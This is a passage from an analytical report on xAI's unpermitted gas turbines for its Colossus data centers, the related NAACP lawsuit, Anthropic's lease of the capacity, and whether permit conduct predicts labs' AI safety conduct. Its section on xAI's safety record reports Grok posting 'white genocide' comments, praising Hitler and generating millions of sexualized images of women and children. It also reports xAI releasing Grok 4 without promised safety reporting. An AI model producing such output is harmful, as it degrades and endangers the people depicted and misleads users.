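Greenberg Traurig identified another problem with the government's position. Enforcement discretion normally means that an agency knows of a legal obligation and decides how strictly to enforce it. Here, neither the EPA nor Mississippi had required xAI to get permits for the temporary turbines. Deciding that the law does not apply is different from deciding to overlook a violation, and people can usually challenge a final decision of the first kind in court. The EPA's January rule also seems to contradict the idea that the agency had rejected the NAACP's interpretation.

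In a telephone conference in August, Brown told the parties that she intended to deny the government's request. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit before she had issued a written ruling, and the appeals court refused to pause the case. Brown later wrote that the appeal was premature because her remarks in the conference were not a ruling.

Brown's October order gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. The government used that pleading to seek a declaration that the lawsuit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". Brown had rejected largely the same argument four days earlier, so she is unlikely to accept it now. The government may mainly want another ruling that it can appeal.

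### The national-security argument

The Justice Department supported its motion with a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He described the model as one of only four proprietary frontier models that can support national-security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on both Secret and Top Secret networks.

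The military uses a version of Grok called Grok Gov. According to Stanley, it helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He warned that a shortage of energy or reserve computing capacity would severely affect many of the tools that military and civilian staff use.

xAI made similar claims. In its June motion, it argued that Grok would largely stop working if it suddenly lost the turbines' power, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). xAI also told the Fifth Circuit that the military relies on Grok for targeting, as Bot Mutiny reported. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added an economic argument. In a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), he urged action to protect "vital state and national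 interests". xAI's investment in the state was worth about $20 billion.

In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, Laura Thoms, the group's director of enforcement, rejected the security argument and called the government's filing a desperate attempt to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution law. CNN (2026) reported that Thoms had been a senior environmental enforcement lawyer at the Justice Department until the previous August.

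xAI is probably right that an immediate shutdown would disrupt Grok, since Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026. The connection to military operations is less clear. The passages from Stanley's declaration that the department quotes do not explain whether Grok Gov runs at Colossus 2, or how much computing capacity the military needs. His warning about reserve capacity is also hard to reconcile with xAI's agreement, a month earlier, to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. And by Stanley's own count, three other models could support national-security work, although he said that Grok Gov had features none of them offered.

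xAI could also have reduced the risk to the military by applying for permits earlier. MZX Tech applied for the permanent plant's permit on August 22, 2025, and received it on March 11, 2026, less than seven months later. Officials had hurried that application. The NAACP cites correspondence between EPA and MDEQ employees about the "rush to get this permit finalized". But a government that considered the turbines vital to national security would have had good reason to hurry an application for them too.

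No court has yet decided how much weight the security argument deserves. The Justice Department claimed an absolute right to dismiss the case, so it told Brown that its reasons should not affect her decision. She called the national-security rationale irrelevant to that motion. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the lawsuit but did not decide whether the military needs the turbines.

The argument could matter much more when Brown rules on the injunction, because she must consider the hardship to each side and the public interest. Even if she thinks xAI probably broke the law, she could decline to order an immediate shutdown, give xAI time to find other power, or stop only the turbines without catalysts.

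### What the outcome would mean for other AI sites

If Brown's interpretation survives, an AI company will not be able to rely on a state regulator's letter when federal rules contradict it. Before the October rulings, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to treat a state's approval as important but not conclusive. Getting a permit later would not erase the earlier violation, at least in Mississippi, where the rules expressly preserve liability for building without one. A company that built before getting a permit could owe penalties for each day it ran without one, even if its permanent plant was legal.

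Brown's decision does not bind judges in other cases, but a Fifth Circuit ruling would bind federal trial courts in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. An appeal could therefore affect many more data centers than the original case.

If a higher court instead ruled that the turbines were mobile, other companies would have a strong reason to copy xAI. They could start running a data center on portable turbines without a public hearing or a regulator's decision on pollution controls. "That's going to be replicated in many other places," Gerrard, of Columbia University, told CNN.

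If the government instead wins on its power to dismiss, the meaning of "mobile source" would remain unsettled, and neighbors could not get a court to decide it if the administration objected. A company with allies in the administration could then build with much less legal risk than one without them. The department asked for dismissal with prejudice, which prevents a plaintiff from bringing the same claims again, so that protection might outlast the administration. Nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar citizen-suit provision, so the government could try the same approach in cases about water pollution or endangered species.

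The EPA could also change the rules for future sites, whoever wins the lawsuit. If it adopted standards that treat portable turbines as nonroad engines, companies could use certified turbines without a preconstruction permit. The turbines would still have to meet emission limits, but neighbors would lose the hearing and site-specific review that come with a permit.

The injunction is urgent for Southaven because xAI must remove the last temporary turbine by July 14, 2027. If the courts have not ordered a shutdown by then, there will be none left to shut down, and the remaining dispute will be mostly about penalties.

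## Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, the day the NAACP asked a federal court to stop the turbines in Southaven, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with xAI, was founded out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, available within the month. xAI still owns the processors.

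Anthropic was short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for 10, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers kept running into usage limits. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled some of the limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and said that the new capacity would directly help paying subscribers. Colossus 1 was built to train models, but Anthropic apparently wanted it first for serving customers, which could free its other processors for training.

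xAI could spare the building because it had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, as Musk explained in remarks reported by Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Musk had once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". The two companies also discussed putting data centers in orbit. xAI argued that AI's need for computing was outgrowing the power, land and cooling available on Earth, which is the same shortage that led it to bring turbines to Memphis.

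### The price and the sites it covers

Anthropic's announcement gave no price. The widely reported figure of $1.25 billion a month comes from the prospectus that SpaceX filed on May 20. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the relevant passage, which covers computing capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" and does not break the sum down by site. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described the payment as part of an expanded deal.

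Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed the expansion the same day, writing that the company would be "scaling up on GB200 capacity in Colossus 2 throughout June", according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The GB200 is a newer Nvidia system than most of those in Colossus 1. Anthropic had been a tenant of Colossus 1 for about two weeks when it announced that it would also use Colossus 2.

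The terms changed again before Anthropic's own share offering. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives an intermediate figure from a filing that Reuters saw in September.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Capacity | Price | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
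| May 6 | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 processors | Not given | Not given |
| June 12 | Both sites, about 325,000 processors | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| September | Nvidia processors in SpaceX's data centers | Up to $84.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice |
| October 26 | Several agreements, with full delivery expected in December | Up to $120.5 billion in total, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

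The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, since the companies can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic's payments at full delivery would come to $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion it spent on computing from all suppliers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

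Anthropic already had all of Colossus 1 in May, so any processors it has added since must be somewhere else, most likely in Colossus 2.

### How Colossus 1 was powered

When Anthropic moved in, Colossus 1 ran on grid electricity and gas turbines. xAI had shut down the last unpermitted turbines there about ten months earlier. The county's permit allows 15 turbines with selective catalytic reduction to generate up to 247 megawatts, though only exhaust tests could show how well the catalysts were working when Anthropic arrived. Epoch AI found that by February 2026 a third grid substation looked complete and had cables running to the building.

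The computing hardware can draw 340 megawatts. At full load, at least 93 megawatts would have had to come from the grid even if every permitted turbine ran at full output, and cooling would add to that. The grid's actual share could have been much higher. Epoch AI's timeline doesn't separate grid power from turbine power, and the permit lets xAI run the turbines day and night, so the size of the grid connection alone doesn't show how much gas xAI burned for Anthropic.

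By mid-June there were also solar panels next to the data center. The climate writer Ketan Joshi put their capacity at 30 megawatts and calculated that they would produce about 0.05 terawatt-hours a year, less than 2% of the roughly 2.9 terawatt-hours that Colossus 1 consumes. The panels therefore make little difference to the site's emissions.

### Anthropic and the unpermitted turbines

Colossus 2, by contrast, had no utility power as of May 2026 and depended on the unpermitted turbines in Southaven. The 41 permanent turbines had not yet been built, and Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that at least 27 were under construction in July. When Anthropic scaled up at Colossus 2 in June, it was therefore almost certainly using power from the turbines the NAACP was suing to stop.

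The filings allow a rough estimate of the power that Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would have drawn. Subtracting the 220,000 processors in Colossus 1 from the June total of 325,000 leaves about 100,000 in Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's timeline, xAI added 30,000 processors in the GB200 configuration to Colossus 1 in July 2025, and the site's computing load rose by 62 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, Anthropic's processors in Colossus 2 would have drawn about 200 megawatts. That is more than the 150 megawatts Musk first wanted from the Memphis utility, but only about 11% of the capacity the Southaven plant had reached by mid-July.

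Mississippi regulators counted 46 turbines at the plant in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, while Anthropic was moving in, according to Scientific American. The increase does not prove that xAI brought in the extra turbines for Anthropic, because xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, in the same data center and had begun adding turbines in March, before either company announced a deal.

### Who objected

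Much of the early criticism concerned what xAI had done at Colossus 1 before Anthropic leased it. On the day of the announcement, Wittenberg's *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center* (2026) mentioned the unpermitted turbines of the site's first year. xAI had also delayed its promised water-reuse plant, so the data center would keep using the city's drinking water to help cool the processors Anthropic was renting.

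At least one customer left Anthropic. The newsletter Climate Insiders reported that Daniel Gershenson and Enduring Planet, a climate finance company, had publicly cancelled and switched to Google's Gemini. The newsletter's author complained that most online commentary confused the two sites, and explained that Anthropic was renting the one with permitted turbines. The author still objected that Anthropic was paying the same operator and so supporting the way it built, but kept using Claude because they had seen no evidence that Gemini was meaningfully cleaner.

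That distinction was correct when the newsletter made it, but the extension to Colossus 2 soon made it outdated. The accusation that Anthropic was using the unpermitted turbines was wrong in early May but would have been right by the end of June.

Joshi, in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, thought the deal was consistent with Anthropic's record. In a July 2025 white paper, the company had urged the US government to set targets for new gas generation, along with more solar and nuclear power. Joshi also criticized Anthropic because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Meta, it published no formal account of its energy use and emissions. Many people had recently moved from ChatGPT to Claude because they considered Anthropic more ethical, and Joshi suspected that these new users were part of the reason Anthropic had run short of computing capacity.

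Joshi calculated the energy figures as if Colossus 1 ran entirely on gas burned at the site. The 15 permitted turbines could generate at most about 2.2 terawatt-hours in a year of nonstop use, so at least a quarter of Joshi's estimate of 2.9 terawatt-hours must come from elsewhere. This weakens the claim about local exhaust more than the claim about the climate, since the regional grid burns fossil fuels too. Joshi also found 184 planned or operating data center projects with larger greenhouse gas emissions than Colossus, which suggests Anthropic would have had trouble finding a clean alternative of the same size.

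In *Claude prompts will soon directly poison lungs in South Memphis*, the pseudonymous blogger McFoxo (2026) went further and blamed the lease on Anthropic's "TESCREAL" ideology. Critics use this acronym to group together transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and related movements, several of which have shaped thinking about AI safety. McFoxo argued that this ideology explained both Anthropic's demand for computing power and its indifference to the neighbors. McFoxo also accused Claude's admirers of a double standard for criticizing Colossus when it ran only Grok but treating its air pollution as a complicated issue after Anthropic leased it.

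Measurements of air pollution around Colossus 1 conflict, and they don't establish the "clinically significant" decline in air quality that McFoxo describes. The accusation of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. The measurements were just as uncertain when Grok was the only tenant, so anyone who became cautious about them only in May 2026 was probably responding to the change of tenant.

In November 2026, the advocacy group Climate Power said in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) that, according to its own tracker, Anthropic's data centers had a larger air pollution footprint than those of xAI and SpaceX. The group also cited reports that Anthropic was investing $3.4 billion in gas infrastructure. Its president, Lori Lodes, said that Anthropic had been one of the cleaner companies when the tracking began but now "cannot claim to be the responsible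 alternative."

The headline comparison is difficult to use without knowing whether the group counted the Memphis sites as Anthropic's or xAI's. If it counted them as Anthropic's because Anthropic rents them, part of the change is the same exhaust moved from one company's total to another's. If it left them with xAI, Anthropic's other suppliers must have become much dirtier or much larger. The announcement does not state which method the group used, or whether the footprint includes planned generators as well as running ones.

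Scientific American quotes Memphis campaigners on xAI and the federal government, but not on the lease. KeShaun Pearson told the magazine that he wanted a moratorium on data centers, a demand that does not depend on which company uses the processors. Sarah Houston, the director of Protect Our Aquifer, a local water group, told the city council that finishing the water-reuse plant would cost another $100 million. Anthropic's payments would cover that in less than three days at the May rate and in about one day at the full October rate. The city has no binding agreement requiring xAI to finish the plant. According to the head of the city utility, SpaceXAI's president said that work could resume in early 2027.

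### Anthropic's energy commitments

The May 6 announcement does not mention turbines or the people of Memphis. It does mention Anthropic's recent promise to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its US data centers. In describing its plans abroad, Anthropic added that it was exploring how to extend this promise to other countries and invest in communities that host its facilities.

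The price promise has little to do with what opponents in Memphis and Southaven were complaining about. A data center raises other people's electricity bills mainly by adding demand to the grid or by making the utility build new equipment. Colossus 2 avoided most of that by using its own turbines, but they exposed its neighbors to noise and exhaust, which a refund on electric bills would not address. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether a site that Anthropic rents from SpaceX counts as one of "our data centers".

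Such a promise could even make private turbines more attractive. If a company has to pay for price increases on the grid but not for harm from its exhaust, it saves money by generating power on site. The White House promoted a similar arrangement in March 2026 through a voluntary pledge for AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need, and xAI signed it. A commitment to use only power from turbines with air permits and catalysts would have been more useful to Southaven.

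### Does renting reward the builder?

xAI got its data centers running early by using turbines before it had permits for them, and Anthropic is now paying for the result. The sums are large enough to matter to the owner. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. By Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build, about ten months of payments at the May rate.

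Penalties look small beside the lease income. The maximum of about $61 million for a single violation at Southaven equals a day and a half of payments at the May rate. The NAACP alleges more than one violation, but even several times that sum would not outweigh the advantage of having capacity to rent during a shortage. SpaceX evidently expects to continue in the same way, since it disclosed plans in its prospectus to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, $2 billion of them mobile, as The Decoder reported. The company did warn investors that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

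Anthropic's defenders can reply that Colossus 1 already existed. Refusing to rent it would not have undone the year its turbines ran without permits, and they had permits by May 2026. Another company would probably have rented it instead. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to say so, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the contract and so did not have to publish it. But computing capacity was scarce, and Anthropic itself was committing more than $540 billion to future computing and infrastructure.

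This is a good defense of renting Colossus 1, but SpaceX also described the agreements as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家. Idle processors use much less electricity than busy ones, so if many of them were idle, Anthropic's arrival increased the site's demand for power and possibly its exhaust. The permit limits how much the exhaust can increase. Anthropic's defenders can argue that the processors would otherwise have stood idle or that someone else would have used them, but the lease's effect on the neighbors differs between these two cases.

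The defense does not work for Colossus 2. Its turbines had no air permits, the NAACP had already sued over them, and xAI was still adding more when Anthropic expanded there. Mississippi considered the turbines exempt and no court had yet ruled otherwise, but the EPA had rejected that reading of federal law in January. A company with Anthropic's resources could have found this out before signing.

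The agreements also affected Anthropic's bargaining power. Under the June terms, it could have given notice from about August 2026. The October terms keep it from giving notice under one agreement until January 2027 and under the other until March, so it could not leave both before about the end of May. xAI must remove its last temporary turbine by July 14. Anthropic therefore gave up the right to leave for most of the period when threatening to leave could still have sped up the turbines' removal. According to Musk, SpaceX had asked for the original short term, so Anthropic may not have valued that freedom much.

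If other customers were waiting, Anthropic would have achieved little by refusing the lease, but it might have achieved more by attaching conditions. It was taking more capacity than most customers could afford, and it could have offered to pay slightly more for power from turbines with catalysts or made some payments depend on permits. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes cover capacity, price and notice, but not pollution.

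### A safety-minded tenant and a possible alliance

Before May 2026, AI safety advocates could have supported the turbines' opponents in Memphis without harming any lab they favored, because only xAI used the site and few advocates considered it careful. After the lease, a successful campaign to stop the turbines in Southaven would also have taken computing power from Anthropic.

Safety advocates would disagree about whether that is a drawback. Some want every frontier lab to slow down, and for them it matters little whether a data center runs Grok or Claude. Others think powerful AI is coming anyway and would rather have a relatively cautious lab in the lead. On that view, Anthropic needs computing power to keep up, and closing a site it rents could leave less careful competitors ahead. Someone with this view could still want the turbines to have permits and catalysts, but would be a poor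 ally for Pearson's moratorium.

Local opponents have their own reason to be wary of AI safety advocates. None of the lease's critics quoted here represents an AI safety organization, and McFoxo treated concern about advanced AI as part of the cause of the problem. A Boxtown resident who learns that a lab founded over safety concerns is now paying xAI may wonder what the lab means by "safety". Advocates who want to work with residents would have to be willing to criticize Anthropic over Southaven as openly as they criticize xAI.

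Such a partnership could also put pressure on Anthropic now that it leases Colossus 1. Anthropic markets itself as responsible and has already lost at least one customer over Memphis, while Musk's companies kept adding turbines during a lawsuit and months of protest. Anthropic can first give notice under one of its agreements in January 2027. From then on, it could make staying conditional on earlier removal of the turbines without catalysts, or on money to finish the water plant.

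## Whether conduct over permits says anything about conduct over AI safety

AI safety advocates could care about the turbines even if they had no interest in air pollution. xAI twice started a gas plant without an air permit and kept it running while others disputed its reading of the law. A company that starts a plant before getting a permit might also release an AI model before finishing the safety work that a rule requires.

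A lab's conduct over permits is evidence about its conduct over AI safety only if the two have a common cause. One possible cause is the willingness of xAI's leaders to take legal risks for speed. In that case, the Memphis dispute is a reason to worry about xAI but is weak evidence about other labs. Another possible cause is financial incentive. If a few months' head start is worth far more than any fine, every lab faces the same temptation, including those with better reputations.

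### xAI's safety record

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a lab reports how it tested a model and what it found. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that the company had committed to sharing such results. A draft of its safety framework, the policy for controlling severe risks, had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, which xAI (2025) dated August 20, no longer contained them.

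The closest parallel to the turbines in xAI's safety record is that the company launched Grok 4, and the thresholds it had crossed then disappeared. But the draft containing those thresholds was xAI's own proposal, not a law. xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the launch, and it published the card for Grok 4.1 on the day it released that model in November.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI scored 16%, slightly below the median of 18% and about half of Anthropic's 34%. It had the lowest score of all, 5%, on the measures a company would take to reduce risk. It did better at describing dangers, and its five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon was the best example in any of the frameworks.

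The current version, in effect since June 30, 2026, makes safety evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use" (xAI, 2026). That resembles a preconstruction permit, except that xAI sets the standard and judges its own compliance. The sections on assessing and reducing risk contain no numerical threshold that would block a release. If a system proves dangerous in use, xAI "may" shut it down temporarily.

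xAI's grades from outside reviewers have fallen. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), it got a D and ranked fourth of eight companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it got an F and ranked seventh of nine. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One criticized "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, which included no data on whether its models could do AI research.

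The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The panel's heavy reliance on public documents is a bigger problem. xAI answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but not for this one, so part of its fall may reflect less disclosure rather than worse practice. The evidence also ends on June 3, before the current framework.

Grok has repeatedly misbehaved in public. In May 2025 it answered unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In July it praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, the day before Grok 4 came out.

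Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to "undress" photographs of women and children. In nine days it generated and posted 4.4 million images, and at least 41% of them, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, according to a New York Times count that the North Carolina Department of Justice cites. xAI then added safeguards, which appeared to reduce the number. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) reports that a group of 35 attorneys general called for more.

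The first state lawsuits came in November, ten months after the uproar, when Virginia and Oregon sued (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The two states allege that Musk's companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). New Mexico has since sued too, alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). Separately, a former engineer claims that xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, 2026). If the claims about staff warnings are true, xAI knew of the danger and went ahead, which is more serious than publishing a model card late.

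xAI's response to California's SB 53 counts against the inference. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. xAI (2025) dated its second framework December 31 and used the law's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI met a clear rule by its deadline, though publishing a document costs far less than delaying a data center.

### Reasons to doubt the inference

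xAI's safety record is poor, as the inference would predict, but it is the record of a single company. A young lab that grew very fast might be bad at both permits and safety because it had too few people working on either. Advocates also don't need the turbines to learn that xAI's safety work is weak, since they can look at that work directly.

Shelby County and Mississippi both accepted the exemption for temporary turbines, so xAI was not openly defying its regulators. This makes its conduct over permits harder to compare with its conduct over AI safety. However, the turbine exemption does not excuse the construction in Southaven without water permits.

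The two laws also have different requirements. The Clean Air Act requires approval before construction, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The people doing the work differ too, since the consultants who prepare air permits do not test Grok for dangerous capabilities. The only overlap is at the top of the company, where the same few people decide how much delay to accept.

A narrower inference survives these objections. In Memphis and Southaven, xAI adopted the reading of the law that allowed it to move fastest, found officials who agreed, and kept going after the EPA rejected that reading. Safety advocates should expect xAI to treat an ambiguous AI rule the same way, but they have much less reason to expect it to break a clear one.

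### Other labs that burn gas on site

If conduct over permits reflected a lab's general attitude to rules, labs with better safety records should also have better permit records. There are few plants to compare. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that xAI had about 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 megawatts of on-site generation running at US data centers in mid-2026. But on-site generation is spreading quickly. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for AI sites and say that what began as Musk's experiment is now mainstream at every lab.

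OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, has a 360-megawatt gas plant built by the developer Crusoe. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that the plant has what Texas calls minor permits, the kind that dry cleaners and auto body shops normally use. These require no public notice, yet they allow 10 turbines and 62 backup diesel generators to emit more than 1,000 tons of harmful pollutants a year. A year later, the developers applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA official who criticized xAI's exemption, said everything should have been in one permit and thought dividing up the project could violate EPA policy.

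Floodlight dates the minor permits to 2024, but those may have covered only the diesel generators. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe was clearing land for the turbines in December 2024 and applied for an air permit in January 2025. After OpenAI announced Stargate that month, Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* described an application for ten turbines as still under review. None of these accounts reports that the turbines ran before they had a permit. At OpenAI's next Texas site, in Shackelford County, the state approved 210 gas generators before operations began, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid*.

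In New Mexico, the developer of Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, tried to stay just below the threshold for a major source. Holbrook and colleagues recount that it applied in November 2025 to build two separate gas plants. One could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year at full output, but the developer asked for a limit of 248.9 tons, 1.1 below the threshold. State officials decided they could not enforce a limit that close to the threshold, and the developer lowered the figure to 245. After about 7,155 public comments and the promise of a hearing, it withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity without burning the gas. Their projected NOx emissions were about 37 tons a year, 92% less than the turbines'. Even after the switch, the state's supreme court paused the permit proceedings.

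Google's case is less advanced. Cleanview reports that Crusoe applied in January 2026 for a permit to build a 933-megawatt gas plant at Google's Goodnight campus in Texas. Anthropic plans more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation at its own Texas campus.

| Lab | Safety score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Permits and on-site gas power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Had no gas plant of its own running by mid-2026, but rents capacity in Colossus 2 |
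| OpenAI | 2.28 | Minor permits at Abilene, then an application for a major one |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Developer applied for a permit; plant not running by mid-2026 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Turbines ran before permits at both Colossus sites |

xAI is last on both measures, which fits the inference. The other three do not line up. Anthropic has the best safety score, but it expanded into a data center that depended on unpermitted turbines. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, though its permits at Abilene have drawn more criticism.

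Even these differences may reflect who runs the gas plants and which state they are in, rather than the labs themselves. Crusoe handles the plants for both OpenAI at Abilene and Google at Goodnight, while xAI runs its own. In Ohio, a contractor is building two 200-megawatt gas plants for Meta. The state created a 45-day approval process in 2025 with no public notice or hearing, so a lab can get its permits in advance there without facing much scrutiny.

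The safety index gives some support to the explanation based on money and competition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Those promises could have slowed the four labs down, and all four loosened them even though none ran turbines without permits at a plant of its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that these voluntary commitments are eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

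### What a day of power is worth

Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. The Southaven plant reached 1,775 megawatts in July 2026. If every megawatt earned money at that rate, the revenue would be:

1,775 × $10–12 million ÷ 365 = about $49–58 million a day

The maximum Clean Air Act penalty for one violation is $124,426 a day, less than 0.3% of the data center's daily revenue. If a court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $8.6 million a day, or 15% to 18% of revenue.

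The weakest assumption is that turbine capacity approximates the data center's load. A plant without a grid connection needs spare turbines, and Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2 at only about 946 megawatts in November. Using that figure makes the penalties a larger share of revenue.

The revenue per megawatt is also uncertain. Thomas supports the estimate with Microsoft's contract to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a range of $9 million to $25 million. Holbrook and colleagues put the figure at $100 million for a lab that sells access to its own models.

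| Load and yearly revenue per megawatt | Revenue a day | One maximum penalty | One penalty per turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,775 MW at $10–12 million | $49–58 million | 0.21–0.26% | 15–18% |
| 946 MW at $10–12 million | $26–31 million | 0.40–0.48% | 28–33% |
| 946 MW at $25 million | $65 million | 0.19% | 13% |
| 946 MW at $100 million | $259 million | 0.05% | 3% |

Anthropic's lease suggests the lowest revenue figures are too low for xAI. At the June price of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic was paying roughly $28 million per megawatt a year if it was using about 540 megawatts across the two sites.

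Although revenue is not profit, a company that has already bought its chips saves little except fuel by leaving them idle, so most of the lost revenue is a real loss. The calculation is less reliable for the part of Colossus 2 that xAI uses to train Grok, because training brings in no revenue until customers pay for the finished model.

Waiting for a permit would also have been so expensive that a company considering only money would have started the turbines. Mississippi took 201 days to approve the permanent plant. If xAI had left its first 27 turbines off for that long, it would have given up $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion at Thomas's rates. The maximum penalty for running them over the same period would be $25 million if they counted as one violation, or $675 million if each turbine counted as its own. xAI would pay that much only if someone sued, won and persuaded the judge to impose the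 maximum.

The NAACP's request for an injunction affects xAI's incentives much more than its claim for penalties, because each day without power would cost xAI about 400 times the maximum penalty for one violation. This estimate assumes the loss of the full turbine capacity.

### Late, local and contested enforcement

More than two years after xAI's first turbines arrived in Memphis, a court ruled that such machines are not mobile sources. Residents, nonprofit lawyers and the NAACP did most of the work of challenging the turbines, and the Justice Department tried to end the case.

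Project Jupiter shows that timing can matter more than fines. Its backers had as much reason to hurry as xAI did, but New Mexico required a decision before the plant could be built, and the public objected while the plant was still only a design. The developer then chose much cleaner equipment. A safety rule for AI models would probably work better if it also applied before release and someone other than the lab judged the results.

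Under SB 53, a company that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, Stelling and colleagues note, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Colossus 2 would earn $1 million in less than an hour on any of the assumptions in the table. Only California's attorney general can seek the fine, so if the attorney general declined to act, as the Mississippi regulator did, nobody could bring the kind of citizen suit that the NAACP used.

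AI safety violations would also be harder to find. The Southern Environmental Law Center could prove that turbines were running by flying over them with a thermal camera. An outsider cannot see that a lab has skipped an evaluation or ignored a bad result, and may depend on an employee to report it. Even though anyone on X could see Grok's sexualized images, the first state lawsuits took ten months.

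Moving across a state line should help a lab less with AI regulation than it did with turbine regulation. The local regulator oversees a power plant, but the European Union's AI rules apply to a model sold in the EU no matter where the company trained it. A lab would have to give up its customers there to escape those rules.

The federal government can be an obstacle or the fastest enforcer. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. That same month, the Justice Department cited national security as a reason to keep xAI's turbines running. A state that tries to enforce a safety rule against a lab the Pentagon relies on should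 expect the same argument.

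## What AI safety advocates did about Memphis

AI safety advocates had no formal role in the dispute over xAI's turbines. Environmental, civil rights and student groups wrote to regulators, appealed the permits, sued in federal court and organized the protests. It is harder to tell whether safety organizations helped informally, for example with money or legal advice.

### Who opposed the turbines

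| Date | Action | Named participants |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Letter asking Shelby County to stop the turbines | MCAP, the Sierra Club, and Young, Gifted & Green, through SELC |
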